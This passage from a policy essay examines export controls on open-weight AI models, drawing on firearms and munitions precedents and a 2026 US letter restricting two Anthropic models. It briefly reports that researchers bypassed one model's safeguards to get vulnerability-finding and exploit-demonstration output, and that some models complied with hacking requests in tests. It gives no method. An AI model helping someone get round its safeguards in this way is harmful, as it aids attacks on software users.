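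Even a rule limited to exploits would cover important defensive work. Software companies often have more reported flaws than they can fix at once, and a working exploit shows which ones are urgent. In 2014, long before language models could generate exploits, Bratus and colleagues described automatic exploit generation as part of the most promising approach to this problem. De Gregorio's wording is narrower and would probably exempt Kimi K3, which never achieved full code execution in testing. But the models it did cover would be the ones defenders most wanted for ranking flaws and checking fixes.

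The 2013 text required that a product be "specially designed" for its purpose. Adding those words to the rule on models would exempt almost every leading model, because developers train them for programming in general. An exfiltration test wouldn't work well either. An examiner can find secret copying in spyware because its makers build it into the product, but a thief can use the same model weights as a tester who has the owner's permission.

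### Exceptions without a known buyer

Supporters of such a rule could reply that ACE already solves this problem. A regulator could define the dangerous capability broadly and exempt banks, hospitals, software makers and incident responders. This is a good answer for closed models, because the developer can decide who gets an account, as OpenAI does with Daybreak, and close accounts that are misused.

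Applying the exception can still go badly wrong. Although Anthropic had customer accounts, it could not apply the June 2026 nationality test in time, so businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

ACE requires the exporter to consider the recipient's country, any government ties and what the recipient will do with the tool. Someone who posts weights for anyone to download can't know these things about future downloaders.

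ACE's ban on exports that the seller has reason to know will lead to unauthorised use is also hard to apply to open-weight models. A company selling to one retailer can look for warning signs about that retailer, but a developer whose model a million people download can be almost certain that some will misuse it without having reason to suspect any particular person. No capable model could qualify for ACE if that general knowledge counted, and the ban would hardly ever apply if it didn't.

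The 2021 rule avoids this difficulty because it keeps the usual exclusion for published software. ACE has therefore never had to cover open downloads, and its record with known buyers is little evidence that it could work for them.

A host such as Hugging Face could require downloaders to prove who they are, which would give the developer a list of recipients, but any recipient could post the file elsewhere. Spyware is easier to control after a sale because, as Anderson and the other signatories note, it needs the seller's continuing support to keep working against new defences. A seller that loses its licence can cut off that support, whereas a copied model keeps working without its developer.

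An exception for defenders would be most useful before a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer could give software makers and incident responders early access through its own service, so that they could fix flaws while it still held the only copy. Defenders who must run the model on their own machines would need a copy too, and the developer would have to trust them to prevent a leak.

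## Moving an item from one category to another

The State Department reviewed the Munitions List for nine years before moving most civilian guns off it in 2020. The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models in one evening in June 2026. A system for classifying models would probably need to allow both slow reviews and quick restrictions, because an ability that looks dangerous now may be commonplace in two years, and a model that seemed harmless at launch may turn out to be dangerous. The effect of moving an item depends largely on who already has it.

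### Civilian guns leave the Munitions List

Until March 2020, an American company needed the State Department's permission to export even a .22 rifle. The department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2020) moved most non-automatic guns to the Commerce Department's list. A gun stayed on the Munitions List if its function was inherently military, or if civilians commonly used that type of gun but it had characteristics that gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage. Pistols left the list because so many civilians own them, although soldiers carry them too. Squad automatic weapons, which are light machine guns, stayed on it, and the State Department added that a single civilian use would not have been enough to remove them.

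Several commenters on the proposal objected that what American gun shops sold was a poor guide to what buyers could get in the importing countries. State agreed that availability varied but replied that the guns still gave nobody a critical advantage. That settles whether exports would weaken the US military, but the critics were mostly worried about crime and trafficking abroad. State relied on licensing to address those dangers, since exporters would still need a Commerce licence for every destination and State would help review the applications. In effect, State used the classification to protect American military superiority and left the other harms to case-by-case licensing decisions.

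An exporter who can't tell which list covers a product can ask State for a commodity jurisdiction determination. The exporter describes the product, its development and its uses, and State consults the Defense and Commerce Departments before answering. If the product isn't on the Munitions List, the exporter looks for the right entry on the Commerce list or asks Commerce to find it. Philip Karn's questions about his book and his floppy disk were such requests. Defense Distributed waited until June 2015 for a decision on ten requests it had submitted in June 2013 about its gun files and related items.

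These requests also help the State Department notice when the list needs changing. A review can add or remove items, and the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) did both.

### Stricter in 2024, looser in 2025

Commerce soon had doubts about how it was licensing the guns it had taken over. On 27 October 2023 it stopped issuing new licences for sales to private buyers in most countries outside the Wassenaar group, and began a review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2024) gives the evidence. Of the guns that foreign police recovered and ATF traced between 2017 and 2021, at least 11 percent, or 18,749, had been lawfully exported from the United States. For countries outside North America the figure was at least 37 percent. In one case a gun licensed for export to one country ended up in a neighbouring country, where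 it was used in a political assassination.

These figures are good evidence that licensed guns reached criminals, but poor evidence that the 2020 transfer caused it. Most of the period they cover came before the transfer, and the bureau acknowledged that some of the diversions did too. Police also trace only some of the guns they recover, so the percentages may not hold for the rest.

The new rule, in force from May 2024, added paperwork, gave semi-automatic guns their own ECCNs and created a presumption that private sales to a list of high-risk countries would be refused. The next administration cancelled it in September 2025. In *Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the list covered 36 countries and complained that the policy had handed those markets to foreign manufacturers "with no benefit to national security". The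 announcement mentions hundreds of millions of dollars a year in export opportunities but gives no figures on diversion.

Commerce kept one part of the 2024 rule, the new ECCNs, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025). This was sensible because officials can still count exports of semi-automatic guns separately, and a later administration could impose stricter requirements on these guns without defining them again. An AI regulator could likewise keep recording which models exceed a capability threshold after dropping the requirements attached to that threshold.

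### The silencer rule of July 2026

In 2020 the State Department considered moving silencers too. It accepted that they were widely available but kept them on the Munitions List because they hide where a shot came from, which makes it harder for an enemy to fire back. The State Department (2026) later applied the same test and reached the opposite result.

The State Department concluded that silencers no longer gave a critical advantage from the combination of growing civilian use around the world, reports that silencers protect hearing, the many foreign manufacturers, and the greater ease of getting the instructions, materials and skills to make one. It did not argue that silencers had stopped hiding gunfire. Silencers specially designed for fully automatic guns stay on the Munitions List, partly because they shed more heat and so have real military value.

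The reasoning is plausible, but the State Department supported it with very little data. In the same document, it said it could not quantify the rule's costs and benefits, partly because nobody knows how common silencers are worldwide. An agency that moved an AI model to a less restrictive category because similar models had spread would have less excuse for offering so little data, since it could download those models and test them.

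Exporters will still need a licence for most destinations, though they will be able to ship silencers made only for shotguns to many allied countries without one. The Commerce Department expects about 200 more licence applications a year. State gave the public a month to comment and set the transfer for 20 November 2026, 120 days after publication. It also noted that courts cannot review what it puts on the Munitions List, and it reads that bar as covering removals, so nobody can challenge the thin evidence in court.

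### Restricting things people already own

Restricting something that people already keep at home is much harder than stopping exports by revoking a licence. Governments have tried several ways to restrict such items.

In 1994 ATF reclassified two 12-gauge shotguns, the Striker-12 and the USAS-12, as destructive devices. The Striker held 12 rounds in a revolving cylinder, and the USAS-12 could take a 28-round drum. Their bores had always been wider than half an inch, but ATF had treated them as ordinary shotguns under the sporting exemption until it decided that their weight, bulk and magazine capacity made them unsuitable for sport. People who had bought one legally could keep it if they registered it by May 2001, and ATF charged them no tax. ATF could use dealers' sales records to find the first buyers.

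Congress took a different approach with its 1986 machinegun ban, which let owners keep and sell guns already registered. The House had voted for the ban in April, so manufacturers had several weeks before the May cut-off to register as many guns as they could. About 175,000 of these older machineguns remain in circulation. Because nobody can add to them, they have become scarcer relative to demand every year, and a gun that once cost under a thousand dollars now sells for tens of thousands.

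Canada has tried to remove certain guns from private hands altogether. In May 2020, after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, the government immediately banned about 1,500 models and variants. It added 324 more in December 2024 and 179 in March 2025. An amnesty protects owners from prosecution while they keep the guns locked away and wait for compensation. The government first set the amnesty to end in April 2022, then extended it to October 2023, October 2025 and October 2026.

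Gun businesses handed in more than 12,000 firearms in the first phase of the compensation scheme. Individual owners have been less willing. The government expected about 200 guns from a trial in Cape Breton in late 2025 and received 25, from 16 people. It opened the scheme to owners nationwide in January 2026, with money set aside for about 136,000 guns.

The pilot was small, and some owners may have been waiting for an election or a court ruling that would let them keep their rifles. But Canada also has incomplete records of the banned guns, which was less of a problem for ATF in 1994. Parliament abolished the national register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, so officials have records for the AR-15, which owners always had to register, but few for banned hunting-type rifles such as the Ruger Mini-14.

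### The holding category for new technology

Commerce can also restrict a technology before writing a permanent entry for it. In 2012 it created a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, for items that no existing entry covers but that give a significant military or intelligence advantage or raise foreign policy concerns. Once Commerce publishes a description of such an item, exporters need a licence to send it to any country except Canada.

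The entry lapses after a year unless Commerce extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. Commerce can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has asked the relevant international group to control the item too. The entry can last beyond three years only if the under secretary in charge finds that national security or foreign policy requires it.

Commerce has already used the category for AI. In January 2020 it restricted software that helps people train a neural network to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. The entry listed the functions the software had to perform, so any company could check its own product against the list.

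Commerce can act faster and more narrowly by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company, usually in confidence, that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop chip and equipment sales to named Chinese customers, often before publishing a wider rule.

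### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable came with strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

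Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad, to transfer it between foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Cyber Security News reports that these conditions would last until Commerce sent another letter. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

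Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

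Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger had been small from the start. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that the letter did not restrict.

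Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the report could repeat the test on Kimi K2.7. The result is a strong argument about the particular flaws Amazon found, but a weaker one about the government's broader worry that someone might use a similar trick to reach the underlying model's much greater hacking ability. Anthropic replied that the trick was narrow and exposed none of that ability.

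### Was access an export?

Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Commerce's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

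The second ground fits the letter badly, because Commerce restricted every foreign person, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The first fits better. The Act mentions informing a single person as one form of interim control, but for technology that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed that process. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to lift the restriction, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

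The more basic objection is that people who use a model through a website never receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with the rule for ordinary programs. Giving a foreigner in the United States a controlled program's source code counts as an export, but giving them the object code does not, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from the object code to the source. Commerce might answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model by training their own on its replies, but the essay replies that this is laborious too and so should not turn a chat into an export. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if it already had it.

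Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority at least partly plausible. He considers the weights the clearest target for export controls, but controlling them alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign staff, not ordinary customers. He also thinks Commerce might treat some dangerous answers as controlled technology, but it would have to show that the safeguards did not work before it could cut off all access on that basis.

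Officials defended the letter mainly on the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He also said that is-informed letters do not need the interagency review that licence applications get, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about such letters in general, but this doesn't answer the lawmakers' question about emerging technology.

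No court will settle these questions soon. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, its lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could use the 0Y521 category next time, once it knows which technical features concern it. That would be fairer than another letter, because every developer could read the description and the restriction would expire unless somebody renewed it.

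### Published weights after a ban

R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The June letter could rely on one because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Whatever its legal faults, the letter stopped all use within hours, and when Commerce reversed its decision, Anthropic could switch the models back on.

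Suppose Anthropic had instead published Fable's weights on 9 June. A letter to the company on the evening of the 12th would have come too late, and the law would also have been against Commerce. Publishing weights hands over the technology itself, so there would be no dispute about whether access is an export, but Commerce would face the published exclusion instead. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might have used that exclusion. This seems doubtful for weights that the company had kept secret, but the exclusion would be a very good defence for an open-weight developer. It would help even against a letter sent before the release, because it covers material that the release itself makes public. To remove that defence, Commerce would need a written exception like the one for gun files.

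Congress could still ban a published model, but the methods that worked for guns would mostly fail. ATF could look for Striker owners in dealers' records, whereas a download site may have only an internet address, and many people will have got the file elsewhere. The 1986 freeze works because the number of old machineguns can't grow. A freeze on weights would let people who already had the file keep it, and each of them could make a thousand identical copies. Compensation makes even less sense, since an owner could delete one copy in front of an official, take the money and keep another.

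A ban could still work through hosting sites and cloud companies, as MacCarthy argues, but it would mostly affect people who obey it. Hospitals and businesses would stop using the model, so they would need an amnesty like Canada's, with a few months to switch to another model before using the old one became an offence. Anthropic's customers had no such period in June, and its absence caused much of the damage.

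Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem with a model. Some already exist in outline for closed models, such as the new filter and the list of approved users, but nobody can apply either to copies of published weights.

### Waiting before publication

A developer can keep these remedies available for longer by releasing a model in stages. It might first give access to a few partners, then offer the model to the public as a service, and publish the weights last. The developer can reverse every stage before the last.

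The June episode shows the value of public use before that final step. CEPA points out that American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its launch, and Anthropic reported thousands of hours of internal and outside testing. Amazon's researchers still found something new within three days. Anthropic and the government took another 18 days to resolve the matter, so a 30-day wait would have covered the whole episode. But one episode is a weak basis for choosing the length of the wait, and 30 days would be too short to catch a flaw that takes attackers months to find.

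A period of public service with the safeguards on is also a poor test for an open release, because users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights. Amazon's way around Fable's safeguards, for example, would hardly matter in an open release. Some outside testers would therefore need a version with the safeguards off during the waiting period, under much tighter security than the public service.

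How long to wait depends on what another month might reveal. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

chance of finding a serious problem × harm avoided > benefit lost through the delay.

If a month's delay costs users $10 million and has a 1 percent chance of exposing a problem that would stop the release, the delay is worthwhile if the problem would have caused more than $1 billion of harm. The chance should fall as testers run out of new things to try, so each further month is harder to justify. Nobody can estimate these numbers well for a new model, but requiring an agency to write them down would at least make it explain why it wanted more time.

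The waiting period should be a standing rule, known long before any particular model is ready. If the government instead announced that it would ban publishing some class of models in three months, developers would have a reason to publish at once, much as gun makers rushed to register machineguns in 1986. The State Department could safely give 120 days' notice about silencers because it was loosening the rules, and exporters gain nothing by acting early under stricter rules.

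Review dates make most sense for decisions to withhold a model. An agency that refuses permission can test the model again six months later, when better defences or similar public models may justify a different decision, and then let the developer publish. If it allows publication first, it can't withdraw the weights later. An emergency measure without a review date may outlast the reasons for it, and the June letter had no review date. The rule on model weights that Commerce gave up in May 2025 remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it.

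An expiry date alone doesn't guarantee a real review. In 2015 the State Department made a "temporary" change to the Munitions List's entry for certain intelligence electronics, and it has kept renewing that change. Its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* notice that took effect in August 2026 extends the change to August 2028. An agency renewing a refusal to publish should have to run new tests and give its reasons.

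The rules must also cover missed agency deadlines. For most export controls, automatic expiry is a reasonable penalty for neglect, because officials can reimpose the control a week later. But if a refusal to allow the publication of weights expired this way, the developer could post them the same day, before officials could reimpose it. A safer rule would keep the refusal in force for a short fixed period after a missed deadline and let the developer ask a judge to order a decision.

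## Foreign availability and models released abroad

An agency can stop an American developer from publishing a model, but a foreign company may publish an equally capable one a month later. Blocking the American model then does little to improve safety, and its developer loses users to a rival. Exporters of physical goods have long complained about the same problem. Congress responded in 1977 with the doctrine of foreign availability, which holds that the government should drop a control once buyers can get an equivalent item from outside the United States, unless the president decides that national security requires keeping it.

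### How officials make a finding

Anyone may ask the Commerce Department to lift a national-security control on this ground. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* call for evidence on four points:

- the country in question makes the item or can get it from a third country
- the supplier is outside US jurisdiction
- the item is comparable in quality, including any feature that was a reason for the control
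- the supply is large enough to make the US control ineffective

For a country such as China, a supply is large enough if it meets the country's military needs. Once officials accept the claim, the Commerce Secretary has four months to decide and one more to announce the result. A positive finding normally ends the licence requirement for the item and for less advanced items of the same kind. The president can override the finding for six months, or 18 with an extension, while trying to persuade the foreign government to cut off the supply. If the talks fail, the control must end.

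The procedure doesn't apply to controls imposed for foreign policy reasons or to the encryption products that President Clinton moved to the Commerce list in 1996. American companies therefore could not use it to force the decontrol of those products by pointing to foreign competitors. A government that wanted to keep a control on model weights could write a similar exception.

The procedure has rarely led to decontrol. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) counted 35 assessments begun by July 1987, of which only nine were finished. Two of the nine led to decontrol, one for saws that cut silicon wafers and one for a type of infrared detector. In three cases Commerce decided that the existing rules had never required a licence, and in four it found no foreign availability. The finished cases took 16 months on average, rather than the 90 days envisaged in the law. The Defense Department often disputed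 findings that an item was available abroad, but had never opposed a finding that it wasn't. GAO (1987) had testified the year before that few companies asked for an assessment.

A later case involved a strong claim of foreign availability. In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association, asked the Commerce Department to lift export controls on certain machines that etch patterns into chips, because a Chinese company now made them too. Officials visited the Chinese manufacturer and a factory that used one of its machines, and in February 2015 they found that the machines were available abroad. Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMI Wins Semiconductor Etch Equipment Export Control Ruling* describes the assessment as the first in more than 20 years.

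Even this did not end the control, because the United States had agreed it with the other Wassenaar countries. Commerce had to ask the State Department to propose the change to them. Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) created a licence exception for civilian buyers. The Wassenaar members agreed to the change in December 2015. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) removed the control in September 2016, 26 months after SEMI's request.

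An open-weight model would satisfy most of the four criteria more easily than an etching machine would. Kimi K3 comes from a company in Beijing, and anyone can download it. Supply is hardly a problem, because files are easy to copy. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. An official could still argue that a country lacks the chips to run enough copies of a very large model. The main dispute would be over quality, because somebody would have to choose the tests for comparing models. The rules also let Commerce restore a control if the foreign supply ends, which will not happen with published weights.

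### The relative clause in ECCN 4E091

Commerce's 2025 entry for model weights used a formula instead of a finding. It did not control a closed model that was less powerful than the most powerful published one. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, this applied even if the closed model exceeded 10^26 training operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the entry ranked models by training operations alone. In effect,

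control line = 10^26 operations or the compute of the largest published model, whichever is higher.

Suppose three American companies have closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a foreign company then publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26.

| Closed model | Training operations | Before the foreign release | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free |
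| B | 2.5 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free |
| C | 6 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

A single open-weight release raises the threshold for open release for every developer at once. Nobody has to file a claim, the Defense Department can't delay the change, and the president can't override it. The threshold can only rise, because nobody can withdraw published weights. Adjusting it automatically spares officials from licensing exports that no longer matter and avoids the 16-month waits that GAO found.

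The clause's weakness is that it compares models by training compute rather than capability. If the foreign model used its compute inefficiently and was worse than model A at everything, A and B would still be exempt from control. If the foreign company instead published a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that was better than all three, the controls would not change. The clause was never tested in practice, because Commerce believed that no existing model met the entry's criteria when it wrote the rule, and it abandoned the rule before companies had to comply.

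A government could apply the same idea to open release by letting a developer publish any model no more capable than the best one already public. This is close to a marginal-risk standard. Since Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests that compared them, its release would have let every American developer publish models at the higher level. The permitted level would depend largely on what developers outside US jurisdiction chose to publish.

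### How long a line can hold

In July 2026, AISI published the best public estimate of how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. It gave both kinds of model the same hacking tests, matched each open model with a closed model that did about as well, and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network, while DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks.

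AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in hacking. AISI warns that the estimate can't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

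Other estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the gap in general capabilities at four to eight months. Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind on hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measures how long the hacking tasks that models can complete would take a human, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. An open model therefore handles tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. A limit based on task length would have to rise more than fourfold a year to keep pace with closed models.

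Suppose a government bars American developers from publishing any model as capable as the best closed model available in January. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones and foreign companies keep publishing, a foreign company will release an equally capable model between May and August. A foreign availability finding takes up to five months even when officials meet their deadlines, so the restriction could be obsolete before they finish the first case. The etching case took 26 months, in which time open models could close a gap of that size about four to six times.

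### The dispute over Chinese models in 2026

Because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, much of the argument in Washington has been about what Americans may download rather than what American developers may publish. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems. An August article by CNAS (2026) makes a case for treating them as a threat. It cites tests by CAISI in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The article also accuses Chinese developers of smuggling American chips and distilling American models.

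The test results are a good reason for a business to be careful about which model it offers customers. They are less relevant to the threat from skilled attackers, who can strip the safeguards from an American open model too. Smuggling and distillation are reasons to punish the developers, but they don't make a model more dangerous to its users.

Officials have considered several responses. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying the listed foreign organisations with controlled American goods without a licence. An interagency panel later approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After Kimi K3 appeared in July, officials discussed regulatory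 pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings.

ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says that putting a company on the Entity List effectively blocks American access to its technology. That seems overstated for open weights. The list restricts what people send to a company, and someone who downloads a public file from Hugging Face sends the developer nothing. Cautious businesses might still avoid a listed company's models.

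Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed the industry letter in response to this talk of restrictions. MacCarthy thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban on open models but went too far in seeking to exempt them from rules on reducing risk. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, and that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse.

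By mid-October, the US government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou sees a narrower approach taking shape, with bans on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences against distillation. Anthropic, for example, now stops users from editing a conversation's history in ways that help them extract Claude's reasoning.

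### China's draft export list

China may itself limit open releases. In July 2026 Reuters reported that its Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. CNAS (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance,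 according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

This is almost the reverse of American practice. In June the Commerce Department treated access to a closed model as an export, but US rules do not control published weights, even when the release itself makes them public. The Chinese draft does not control online access, but its exemption seems to cover only what is already public. A Chinese developer would apparently still need a licence to publish a new model on the restricted list, though an easier one to get. The effect will depend on which models the final list covers and how often officials refuse licences.

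CNAS sees the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights. Developers show little sign yet of publishing less. People have predicted a clampdown since January 2025, but in August Webster observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the releases had continued. The draft is too recent to have had much effect.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep releasing open models. An analyst told Scientific American that US chip controls make open release more attractive, because a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still spread its influence when others host its models. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads outsiders to improve the models, which attracts more users. The Chinese government also gains influence. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*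 cites official promises to help developing countries with AI and a Chinese professor who discusses open models as a "digital public good" that comes with conditions.

If Beijing closed off its best models, an American limit would remain effective for longer. But others could still build on the weights already released, as Rio de Janeiro's city government did in June when it published a model based on Qwen.

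### Control after foreign publication

Khawam's argument that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints is most convincing for the largest models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes even when heavily compressed to four bits each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 just to hold the weights. Most people will therefore use the model through a company that hosts it.

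A hosting company, like the developer of a closed model, can filter requests, watch for attacks and close accounts. A government could require American hosts to do this wherever the model was made, and law-abiding customers would keep their access. A capable attacker could avoid the host by renting chips from a cloud company and loading the weights directly. The cloud company would know who was paying but might not know which model was running, so checking customers' identities would help more there than filtering requests.

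The government has recently concentrated on the computers used for AI. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued the rule on remote access that also removed the abandoned entry for model weights. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

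Officials mainly want to stop Chinese companies from training new models on American chips abroad. If the rule works, it should lengthen the lag, but it won't affect people who run published models on chips they already have. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists reasons to doubt that it will work, including smuggling and uneven enforcement by allies.

International agreement could extend the chokepoints to other countries' hosts and chip makers, but Wassenaar is badly suited to this. Its members change their common lists only by consensus, usually once a year. Russia, a member, could block a new entry for model weights, and China, which is not a member, could ignore one. The members needed four years to fix their text on intrusion software. Even removing a control can be slow. When Commerce lifted its control on wafer saws in the 1980s, getting allied governments to agree took eight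 months, including two in which Commerce and the Defense Department disagreed over the instructions to the US delegation.

### What a delay is worth

AISI's figures support the view that a temporary control is worth having, because it could give defenders a few months' head start. Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time but doubts that they can determine who leads in AI. A control that lasts only six months can still be useful if defenders use that time.

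The opposing view is that a national limit mostly burdens those who obey it, because an American developer has to withhold its model while a Chinese competitor can go on publishing. According to a Lawfare article, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June letter to Anthropic and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run without worrying about borders. The letter did not cause the release, since Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, but it gave customers a reason to want such a model. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* places the episode in a long history of officials trying to avoid controlling either too little or too much.

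Both views can be right, because they apply to different models. Most of the present lag exists without any American restriction on open weights. A restriction adds only the delay between when an American developer would have published a model and when a foreign company publishes an equal one. If the American model matches the best closed models, the added delay is about four to seven months. If it is three months behind them, the added delay falls to one to four months. The delay could be somewhat longer if foreign developers would otherwise have used the American weights to catch up.

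Holding back Meta's planned release of Muse Spark 1.2 would give defenders some months to prepare if the model is well ahead of Kimi K3. If it is no better, users would download Kimi K3 instead.

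## Proposed rules for open-weight release

People who want rules for open-weight release disagree about which models to cover, who should decide and what should happen to a model that fails to meet the rules. One proposal would ban the publication of models above a certain level of danger, while another would require some companies to publish theirs. Some critics oppose any licence based on a model's capabilities.

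### A ban above a weapons threshold

The strictest proposal, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), is an international agreement between governments that nobody may publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. The paper cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. It focuses on virology because pathogens reproduce, so one successful attacker could harm people everywhere. It argues that publishing such weights may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons.

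The threshold would need a more precise definition. A threshold based on written tests might already cover some published models, since gpt-oss-120b scored only slightly below OpenAI's best closed model in 2025. One based on what novices achieve in a laboratory might cover none, because the novices in Active Site's trial did no better with models than without them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want mandatory government testing of safeguards, but they oppose licensing. They argue that best practice changes every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest that the law should instead presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their models to cause great harm.

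These positions are hard to combine for open weights. Somebody has to decide before publication whether a model is above the threshold, and this decision is effectively a licence for models near the threshold. Liability is also weaker after an open release, because nobody can reliably trace misuse to a particular model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open model to do harm.

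### Release in stages

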